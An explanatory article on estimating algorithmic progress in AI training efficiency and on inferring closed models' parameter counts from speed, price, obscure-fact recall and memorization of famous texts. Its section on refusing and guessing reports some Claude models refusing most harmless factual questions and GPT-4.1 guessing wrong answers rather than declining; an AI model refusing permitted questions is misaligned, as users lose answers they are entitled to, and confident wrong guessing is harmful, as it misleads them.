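Part of the newer Qwen model's advantage comes from reasoning at length. It produced about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. This moves some of the compute from training to use, and a measure based only on training compute counts the difference as progress. But the base versions of the two models, which lack the extra training for reasoning, also scored about the same on a different set of tests. This means that much of the saving in training compute must have come from pre-training.

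The Artificial Analysis index may favour newer models. It includes agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and developers hardly trained for those in 2023. Developers may also train their models towards well-known tests. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues checked for this on their own index by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored only 0.12 higher on the reported ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Artificial Analysis index uses different tests, so this is only partly reassuring.

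After considering the rest of the literature, MIRI gave an overall estimate below its headline figure. It expected catch-up of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

### The forecast for September 2026

MIRI used the 20× figure to make a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026, some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters on 10.5 trillion tokens would take about that much compute. One critic, who thought MIRI's method was unreliable, made a similar forecast of 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

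The date has passed, but the current index can't settle the forecast because Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since 2025. It announced version 4.3 of the index in September 2026. At the end of that month, the highest score was 58, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although a much weaker model had passed 65 on the old scale. MIRI doesn't appear to have published a result.

Someone could still settle the question by running the most efficient small models of 2026 on the ten benchmarks of the 2025 version. They could also replace the score of 65 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the new version, though that would change the question slightly. Either way, the winner would probably be an open-weight model, whose compute would be easier to estimate than a closed model's.

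Even a clear result might not do much to show which study is right. MIRI's 80% interval runs from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute needed would have fallen to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 3× a year, 6.3 × 10²³ at 6×, and 6.3 × 10²² at 60×, all of which are within that interval.

### Why 3×, 6× and 60× aren't rival estimates

The studies cover different periods, abilities and stages of training:

| | Ability | Period | Closed models | What the rate describes |
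| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024: 3× | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | A few, with published N and D | Average progress in pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: 6× | Benchmark index | 2023–2025 | Most of the frontier, often with estimated compute | Improvement in the best models beyond what compute explains |
| MIRI, 2025: 16–60× | Benchmark index | 2023–2025 | Some, with estimated compute | Catch-up to scores already reached |

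Training a model to reason can greatly improve its scores in mathematics and coding without making it better at predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. The 3× rate leaves out such gains, while the 6× and 60× rates include them. MIRI's scores include the gains, but it mostly leaves out the compute used in post-training. MIRI thinks this was less than a tenth of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models it studied, with exceptions such as Grok 4.

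The studies also treat distilled models differently. Ho and colleagues excluded them from their main estimates because they wanted to know how ability depends on a model's own training run. MIRI included them because distillation is part of how followers catch up. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models back in, the 2025 rate changed little, from 6× to 5×.

All three studies measure catch-up directly, which allows a fairer comparison. The rate was about 2× a year for text prediction in the 2024 study, compared with medians of 10× in the 2025 paper and 16× in MIRI's analysis. So most of the gap remains when the method is similar. Post-training, the later period and the change from perplexity to benchmarks probably account for much of it, but these all changed together, so their separate contributions can't be determined.

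The rate can also depend on how much compute a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× gain by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring the loss. The improvements they tested together gave a gain of less than 10×, and they estimate that others from the literature would multiply that by less than 10. The total is less than 100× for a developer working at small scale, or at most about 1.5× a year between 2012 and 2023.

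Extrapolation from small experiments could explain much more of the gain at the scale of 2023's models, about 3,360×. Most of it came from replacing LSTMs with transformers and from better balancing model size and data, both of which save more compute in larger training runs.

Measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. Suppose researchers had stopped improving algorithms after the transformer but kept building larger models. Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, measured efficiency would still rise every year relative to an LSTM, but not relative to the first transformers. A yearly rate from one of these studies may therefore not apply to a developer whose budget stays fixed, or to training runs much larger than those in the sample.

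## Does leaving out closed models make progress look faster or slower?

Leaving out closed models can make progress look faster or slower. A missing model may have reached some level of capability before any known model did, or reached it later with less compute. Omitting the first kind usually has the opposite effect on the measured rate from omitting the second. Developers also choose how much compute to use based partly on how good their algorithms are, which can distort an estimate even when no models are missing. In addition, the models and experiments available to outsiders are mostly far smaller than those at the frontier, where the same technique may help more or less.

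### Missing record-setters

Missing models matter most to MIRI's method, because a few record-setting models determine each of its lines. In the comments on MIRI's analysis, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the results depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. He said that both are widely believed to have been trained with a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. He withdrew the objection after seeing MIRI's results without those two models.

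MIRI's author then pointed out that the data leave out OpenAI's o1 because it has no good compute estimate. It would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly took less compute. If so, Grok 3 would not have set a record, and the line for a score of 45, which falls 30,000-fold a year, would be less steep. Shah agreed that missing closed models were a weakness, but he would usually expect leaving them out to make the estimate too low, except when the gap causes a line to start with a model like Grok 3.

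They can both be right, because leaving out an early model can make progress look faster, while leaving out a later one can make it look slower. Suppose the first known model at some level of capability took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and another matched it a year later with 4 × 10²⁴. The measured rate is 100× a year. If a closed model had already reached that level three months before the first known one, with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute required actually fell only tenfold over 15 months, or about 6× a year. If the missing model instead came out a year after the first known one and took 4 × 10²³ FLOP, the true rate was 1,000× a year.

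| Models in the data | First record | Last record | Rate a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two known models | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, month 0 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, month 12 | 100× |
| With the early closed model | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, month −3 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, month 12 | 6× |
| With the late closed model | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, month 0 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP, month 12 | 1,000× |
| With both closed models | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, month −3 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP, month 12 | 40× |

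An early closed model can lower the rate even if it was inefficient. If it had taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the first known model, the hundredfold fall would have happened over 15 months rather than 12, and the rate would be 40×. The rate would exceed 100× only if the early model had taken more than about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A later model affects the rate only if it took less compute than every model before it.

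Both kinds of omission are probably common. The first model to reach a new level is usually a closed one from a leading developer, and often has no reliable compute figure. The later records might belong to small closed models that are cheap to run, such as OpenAI's "mini" and Google's "Flash" versions, whose sizes the companies don't publish.

One of MIRI's checks shows that leaving out models can either raise or lower the estimated rate of progress. The main analysis excluded models with especially doubtful compute estimates, and the check included them. The line for a score of 25 had started with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. With the extra models, it started on 20 June 2024, the day Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rate fell from 210× to 118× a year. The line for a score of 35 gained a record-setting model after its starting point, and its rate rose from 26× to 34× a year.

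The same check shows that adding rough guesses for closed models can distort the estimates. With these guesses included, the line for a score of 50 began with Grok 4, and its rate rose from 2× to more than 10¹⁶× a year. Other high scores had similar problems, so the median of all the lines rose from 16× to 70×. The weighted average hardly changed, from 57× to 55×, but only because MIRI gives no weight to scores of 50 and above.

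GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is missing from the start of the lowest line, came out three and a half months before GPT-4. If it took a tenth of GPT-4's compute, the rate on that line would drop from 16× a year to around 5×.

Shah suggested giving two rates, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. This would stop an unusually inefficient model from setting the starting point for everyone. But most of the compute figures for the second rate would be outsiders' guesses.

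Individual records matter less in a study that fits a trend through all its models, as the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues did. Suppose closed models are always three times as efficient as public ones. Leaving out all the closed models would make the estimated level of efficiency too low but give the right rate of progress, because both groups improve at the same rate. The estimated rate would be too low if the sample included closed models at first but not later. At a true rate of 3× a year, public models two years from now will be nine times as efficient as today's public models, but only three times as efficient as today's closed ones. A study with closed models at the start and only public ones at the end would find a threefold gain in two years, or about 1.7× a year.

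Something like this happened when OpenAI stopped publishing its figures. The 2024 study includes GPT-3 but not GPT-4. The effect on that study was probably small, because most of its models were far from the frontier. It would be much larger in a study of only the most capable models.

### When developers choose compute to suit their algorithms

Even with complete compute figures, the estimate could be wrong, because the formula in the 2024 study assumes that algorithmic quality depends only on the date. All developers in a given year would then have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than universities. If developers with better algorithms tend to use more compute, or less, the fit will confuse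 the effect of compute with the effect of algorithms.

To work out the direction of the error, Whitfill simplifies the formula to include only data, and adds a term ε for how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than the average for that year:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − qt − βε

As before, L is the prediction error, D is the amount of training data, and t is time in years. β measures how much the error falls with more data, and q measures how much it falls with time. The true growth rate of data efficiency is r = q/β. Nobody observes ε, so researchers have to fit the equation without it. This does no harm if ε is unrelated to D. Otherwise, the estimate of β absorbs part of the effect of ε.

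Let g be the growth rate of datasets, and let c be how strongly ε rises with ln D among developers in the same year. Whitfill's result then comes down to

estimated β = β × (1 + c)

estimated q = q − βgc

Dividing the second by the first gives the estimated rate of progress:

estimated r = (r + g) / (1 + c) − g

The error is therefore −(r + g) × c / (1 + c). If developers with better algorithms use more data, c is positive and the estimate is too low. If they use less, c is negative, and the estimate is too high as long as c is above −1.

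When large training runs also use better algorithms, the estimate attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, so each extra token looks more useful than it is. The known growth in data then seems to explain more of the improvement over time, leaving less to attribute to algorithms.

Suppose datasets and data efficiency both grow 3× a year. If c is 0.25, a developer with ten times the data of a rival in the same year is on average about 1.8 times as data-efficient, and a researcher would measure progress of only 1.9× a year. If c is −0.25, the researcher would measure 6.2× a year. With the same c and dataset growth, the researcher would measure about 1.4× a year even if algorithms had not improved.

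Whitfill gives reasons why companies that train on more data could have either better or worse algorithms. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company with much better algorithms may not need to scale up. If Anthropic only wants to have the leading model, and it can beat xAI with a modest amount of data, it has little reason to use more.

The sign of c probably depends on which developers are in the sample. In a sample that runs from university projects to Google, the organisations with the most compute probably also have better methods, which would make c positive. Among the leading companies, c could easily be negative. By outside estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed far less compute than Grok 3 for similar results, and GPT-5 needed far less than Grok 4. However, xAI is the less efficient developer in both pairs, so the differences may reflect xAI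 more than the industry.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper contains a further hint of a negative correlation. The slope behind their main estimate of 6× a year comes from Llama models alone, so differences between developers can't bias it. Their single regression across all models, the kind of fit that Whitfill criticises, gave 20×. A negative c would make the regression's estimate higher, but so could the regression's other weaknesses, and the two estimates' ranges overlap.

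Leaving out closed models can also reduce this bias, though it can add another error. If closed models combine the largest training runs with the best algorithms, omitting them weakens the positive correlation between run size and algorithm quality, so the estimate would understate progress by less.

To test how large the error could be, Whitfill used the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study to generate artificial results with a known rate of progress. Whitfill ran 1,000 simulations for each strength of correlation between data and algorithmic quality. The true continuous growth rate was 45% a year, or 1.57× as a yearly factor. The estimate was 16.5% (about 1.2×) with a correlation of 0.5, and 93% (about 2.5×) with a correlation of −0.5. At the extremes, the estimated growth rate was off by about 4× in either direction. Whitfill had to assume how widely developers differ in quality,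 and warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously.

Whitfill also tentatively suggests, based on a difference in β, that the 2024 study overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, which this bias can't affect, give a β of about 0.37. Whitfill reports Ho and colleagues' value as about 0.04, close to the 0.030 in their preferred fit. The rate of progress is q/β, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

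The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not to the yearly multiplier. Progress of 3× a year corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 1.10 per year. A ninth of that is 0.12, or about 1.13× a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result would halve about every five and a half years instead of every seven or eight months.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts in a piece for Epoch AI that the assumption of equal quality across developers is "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's argument a potentially devastating rebuttal. He still thinks several-fold progress a year is likely, partly because quite different methods support that estimate.

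The factor of nine has weak support. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many reasons other than selection. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

Much of the gap could also come from a constant that the formula behind the experiments includes for the error no model can remove. The simplified formula that Ho and colleagues used for most of their fits leaves it out. In DeepMind's original Chinchilla formula, which includes the constant and has a β of 0.28, a model with a billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens has an error of about 2.70, of which only 0.65 depends on the amount of data. Doubling the data therefore reduces the total error by only about 4%. A formula without the constant would need a β of roughly 0.07 to match that, even with no selection. It would also give a smaller q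 for the same reason, so the ratio q/β could still be about right.

Whitfill's general point still holds. There is a bias if c isn't zero, but nobody knows its sign for the models that matter most. Whitfill suggests looking for something that changed developers' compute without changing their algorithms, or running experiments in which researchers assign the compute and algorithms.

### Experiments far below frontier scale

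*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses experiments, which avoid both the missing compute figures and the selection problem. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements by replacing the modern features of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time.

Most of the compute savings were modest. Moving a normalisation step from after each block of the network to before it cut compute by a factor of 1.87. Replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with the AdamW optimiser, which sets how weights change during training, cut it by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17, and changes to the learning-rate schedule by less than 5%.

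The savings from individual features also don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four older features at once, the transformer needed 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate results gives 3.55 times. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM, compared with a predicted 21.7 times. An old component can do much worse in a modern network than in the network it was designed for, so testing one feature at a time exaggerates each feature's contribution.

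Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so the estimates for them come from other papers: about 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives a total of about 76×, far below the 2024 study's 22,000×.

To test whether scale could explain the difference, they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. After they subtracted a constant for the error that no model can remove, the transformer's error fell in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute, and the LSTM's fell in proportion to C^−0.067. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times larger with each tenfold increase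 in the transformer's compute.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a training budget in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers was worth 352×. The Chinchilla finding, that developers should use smaller models and more data than they had been, was worth another 3.7×, and improvements that don't depend on scale contributed a further 2.6×. In logarithmic terms, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the combined 3,360×. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

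The extrapolation is very long. Anson Ho notes in his essay for Epoch AI that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below a 2023 budget, and that the dependence on scale might change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also say that researchers have put much less work into scaling up LSTMs than transformers, so better settings for the LSTM might shrink the gap.

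If they are right, leaving out the largest training runs should make progress look slower than it is at the frontier. The Forethought essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates the size of the effect using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency doubled about every 7 months (roughly 3.3× a year). If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months (roughly 1.9× a year).

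The same argument may not apply to current models. Open and closed developers have both used transformers for years, so the switch from LSTMs no longer separates them. When Gundlach and colleagues scaled up a transformer with several features from around 2017, its scaling exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version, so the newer design's advantage grows by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. Scale could hide much of the recent progress at the frontier only if developers have found newer techniques whose value grows faster than this.

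Mixtures of experts could be one innovation whose advantage grows with compute. Forethought cites two studies comparing them with ordinary transformers. One puts their advantage at 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues assumed 2×. Although the estimates differ, the advantage grows with compute in both studies. Reinforcement learning may also work better at larger scales, since a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before rewarding success can teach it anything. Forethought thinks this is likely, but knows of no study that has measured reinforcement learning's compute multiplier at different scales.

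Better data may instead help less at larger scales. Forethought also cites a paper claiming that filtering training text helps small models but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A small model can't absorb much, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal. A large model can learn from poor text as well as good, and heavy filtering may leave so little text that the model has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times.

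This matters because data accounted for most of the gain in a recent public experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained new models with combinations of open training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction error isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

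At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by 12× and the newer recipes reduced it by 3.7×. Using both reduced it by about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year. That is well below the 44× expected from multiplying the separate gains. It is also far below the 2024 study's estimate of 3× a year, which would come to more than 700× over six years.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate may be too low. Some recipe improvements mainly keep large training runs stable, so they have little effect in small ones. The experiment also left out synthetic data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, and other benchmarks might have given different results. But they also think the gains from data might be smaller in large models. Their largest runs used about 1/30,000 as much compute as GPT-3. If recipes matter more at the frontier and data matters less, the 1.57× could be too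 low or too high for the models of 2025.

All these experiments omit any technique that a developer has kept secret, because researchers can't add or remove a feature they don't know exists. Gundlach and colleagues list less widely known innovations among the things they didn't test. A study based on benchmark scores doesn't have this limitation. GPT-5's score reflects everything OpenAI did to train it, published or not, so researchers would need only an accurate compute figure to include OpenAI's secret methods in the estimate.

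Secret techniques make the experimental rate too low only if their lead over public ones is growing. If the leading developers' methods are always a year ahead of what they publish, an experiment on published methods will find the right rate, but a year late. The lead has quite possibly grown since 2023, given how much less the developers now disclose.

Public experiments can also count gains that don't carry over to frontier models. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A leading developer can test such an idea in a large run and drop it if it fails, but academics who can only afford small runs would still record it as progress.

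## Can the size of a closed model be inferred from outside?

Outsiders can estimate a closed model's parameter count, but even the most widely tested method is often off by a factor of two or three. Researchers have tried four kinds of evidence: how fast and cheaply a model runs, how many obscure facts it gets right, how well it has memorized famous texts, and the timing and probabilities of its responses. They can check a method on open-weight models, whose sizes they know, before applying it to closed ones.

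A mixture-of-experts model has both a total and an active parameter count, and the methods don't all estimate the same one. Among the open-weight models that Nikolić tested, the active share ranges from about 4% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 16% for one of Baidu's ERNIE models, going by the counts in their names. Someone who knew a closed model's total exactly could still be wrong about its active count by a factor of four.

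### Speed and price

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, each stored in one byte, and a chip can read 3 trillion bytes a second. The chip can read all the parameters 30 times a second, so it can't write more than 30 tokens a second for one user. With half as many parameters, the limit would be 60.

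In real services, providers split a model across many chips, which makes it faster until the chips spend too much time communicating. They also process many users' requests in one batch, so that the chips read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. A larger batch makes each token cheaper but slower. Because a provider can trade speed for a lower price with the same model, an outsider needs to look at both.

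Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. It includes limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth (how fast chips can read from memory), network bandwidth and communication delays. For each cost per token, it searches for the batch size and the way of splitting the model that give the fastest output. One result, reported in Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, is that the time per token grows with the square root of model size and shrinks with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Turned around, this gives

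size ∝ (time per token)² × (memory bandwidth)^(2/3)

The estimate is fragile because it depends on the square of the model's speed. If a provider runs a model at half the speed it could reach, an outsider who assumes full speed will overestimate its size fourfold. If the chips have twice the assumed memory bandwidth, the estimate will be too low by a factor of about 1.6.

The best-known estimates of this type are from 2024. Epoch AI put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters because it generated 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives a guess of about 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The guess assumes that Anthropic's price included a large markup and accounts for how little the model slowed down, even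 with 100,000 tokens of context. Epoch AI calls its figures for closed models "rather uncertain" but infers that the leading models were about a tenth the size of GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters.

Outsiders don't know the provider's hardware, batch size, profit margin or the number of bits it uses to store each parameter. Halving the bits halves the data the chips have to read, so the model looks smaller than it is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of two or more. That figure seems to be an allowance for the unknowns rather than an error rate measured on models of known size.

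It is also unclear whether the speed of a mixture-of-experts model indicates its active or total parameter count. When the chips serve a single user, they read only the active experts. In a large batch, different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips may have to read nearly all of them at every step, and speed then depends partly on the total parameter count.

### Obscure facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, avoids assumptions about hardware by testing how many obscure facts a model can recall. Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, which a model can often work out, the year a small museum opened has to be stored in the model's parameters. If there are about 500 plausible years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, and earlier experiments suggest that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter. A model that can recall more such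 facts therefore needs more parameters.

Li wrote 1,400 questions and used six models of increasing size to sort them into seven tiers of difficulty, with 200 in each. The easiest tier consists of questions that a model with half a billion parameters could answer, and the hardest of questions that none of the six could. Most of the harder questions ask for facts such as founding years, taken from the public database Wikidata, or for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Another AI model grades the answers, and a model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. In a revised version of the study, Li dropped 89 questions, mostly because two people or places shared a name.

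He then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

N is the total number of parameters in billions. The slope of 0.159 means a model ten times larger has about 16 percentage points higher accuracy on the questions. The intercept of 0.242 follows from the slope and the sizes Li reports.

To estimate the size of a closed model, one solves for N. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives

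log₁₀(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 ≈ 3.67

so N is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion. Li's 90% prediction interval is a factor of 3.2 either way, or 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate is very sensitive to the score, since five more percentage points would double it.

| Model | Accuracy | 90% interval for total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
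| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 76.5% | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

To test the method, Li removed one open model at a time, fitted the line to the other 92, and predicted the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of models and within a factor of three for 86%. Some errors were much larger. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its true size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

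The line explains 91% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.91), but the wide range of model sizes raises that figure. Among the 41 mixtures of experts alone, the total parameter count explains 67% of the variation and the active count explains 41%. This makes sense if a model stores facts across all its experts, including those it doesn't use for a given token. The method therefore estimates the total, but the evidence for this is weaker than the two percentages suggest. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) points out that most of the mixtures of experts in the first version of the study had similar active counts, which lowers the second percentage. The median prediction errors were also close, at 1.69× using active parameters and 1.49× using the total.

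#### Does the score rise with better training?

A study of algorithmic progress needs a measure of model size that doesn't change when training methods improve. Otherwise, newer models will look larger than they are, and the study will attribute some of their gains to scale. Most benchmarks don't meet this requirement. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, open models of a given size improved by about 2 percentage points a month.

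Li found almost no such trend for obscure facts. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not significantly different from zero. If accuracy at a fixed size had improved as quickly as other abilities seem to have, it would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC reanalysed the first version of the data, allowing for differences between developers and between model families, and also found no clear trend.

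A small trend could still matter. The top of Li's 95% interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 8 points over two years, which would make a new model look roughly three times as large as a two-year-old model of the same size. In the other direction, one commenter on the critique suggested that developers may stop training on very obscure text because it has little commercial value, which would make future models look too small.

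#### Refusing and guessing

The method can underestimate the size of models that decline to answer, because it counts a refusal the same as not knowing. Its estimates for Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li doesn't believe this drop is real, because the later versions refuse to answer far more often. He treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

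Refusals can change the size estimate a lot. In one of the harder tiers, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Their overall scores were 72.6% and 51.1%. The formula therefore gives 1.1 trillion parameters for 3.7 Sonnet and about 50 billion for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 may be smaller, but a more than twentyfold reduction is hard to believe.

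Guessing has the opposite effect. When GPT-4.1 didn't answer one of the hardest questions correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98–99% of the time rather than declining to answer. The revised scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model that always guesses will sometimes be right by chance and appear larger than an equally knowledgeable model that declines.

Letting a model think before it answers can also change its estimated size, even though its parameters stay the same. Across 30 models tested with and without thinking, the average gain was only 2.3 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3. The formula's estimate of its size would be twelve times larger with thinking on.

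A further problem for the largest closed models is that Li had hardly any open models of similar size to compare them with. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters, and the larger has 1.6 trillion. Almost the whole interval for GPT-5.5's size lies above that. The formula can't be used for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Li used that model to choose the questions for the second-hardest tier.

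#### The argument over scoring

The first version of the study, published in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reran it and found that this figure depended on a scoring error. Li subtracted a point for each confident wrong answer. He wrote that a model's score in a tier could therefore fall below zero, but his code replaced negative scores with zero.

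Raising negative scores to zero helped small models most, because they tend to guess when they don't know the answer, and many of them should have scored below zero in the hard tiers. The change narrowed the gap between small and large models. Each extra point of accuracy then seemed to require a bigger increase in size, so the estimates for the best closed models became enormous.

Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two researchers. With the flagged questions removed and negative scores allowed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They claim that the method is too sensitive to such choices, not that 1.5 trillion is right.

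Their correction also made the method worse at predicting sizes that are already known. The share of variation that the line explained fell from 92% to 82%, and the prediction interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7. One commenter objected that any scoring rule is arbitrary, so there was little reason to choose one that did worse on open models. The objection is fair, but a good fit to open models doesn't guarantee good estimates for closed ones. The scoring rules differ mainly in how they treat guesses and refusals, and closed models may guess and refuse differently from open ones. Sturb and LawrenceC also tried subtracting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. That version fitted the open models best, but they thought its estimates for closed models looked too low.

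Li accepted the criticism. In a reply under the username bojieli, he gave ten estimates for GPT-5.5, ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, using different scoring rules and sets of open models. He concluded that for now the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". He also said that he and his AI coding agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review.

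In the revised version, Li stopped subtracting points for wrong answers, so the treatment of negative scores no longer matters. This version estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, down from 7.6 trillion under the same rule in his reply. Li reports that removing the bad questions changed individual estimates by less than 5%, so something else must explain most of the drop, perhaps the changes to the set of open models. The new interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion still covers all ten estimates in his reply.

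#### Shared mistakes

Li's questions can also help show whether two models share the same weights, and this use depends less on the scoring. Models trained separately almost never give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact, while versions built on the same weights often do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the hard questions that both got wrong. Between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the figure was below 10%, similar to that for unrelated models.

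This suggests that OpenAI trained these releases separately, or at least changed the underlying model substantially. Measuring algorithmic progress requires a separate compute figure for each release with its own pre-training run. But the evidence is thin, because each comparison uses only 11 to 48 questions.

### Famous texts

Nikolić also uses memorization to estimate size, but with texts that probably appear many times in every large model's training data. He gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 such texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. Larger models memorize these texts better, so they get more of the words right. The test needs 123,000 prompts per model.

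All models need to have seen the texts about equally often, and Nikolić found some evidence that they have. Texts that were easier for one model were usually easier for the others too. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the 37 texts was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for four obscure texts.

Nikolić estimates a model's size from its results in two ways. He combines all the results into a single score and fits a curve relating that score to size. He also compares the model with open models one by one. If it does significantly better than an open model with 70 billion parameters, he concludes that it probably has more than 70 billion.

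Both methods worked well on 19 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, all of them dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, the curve always predicted its size to within a factor of two. In the one-by-one comparisons, about 90% of the conclusions that one model was larger than another were correct.

The size of a mixture-of-experts model is harder to estimate. The curve gave 90 billion parameters for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which has 235 billion in total and 22 billion active. Nikolić therefore claims only a lower bound on the total. The bound is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beat, whichever is larger.

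None of the 16 mixtures of experts he tested was smaller than its lower bound, but with only 16 tests, the method could still fail up to 17% of the time. The bounds were often far below the true size, ranging from 11% to 86% of it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro each have about a trillion parameters, but their lower bounds were 405 billion and 111 billion.

| Closed model | Lower bound on total parameters |
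| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion |
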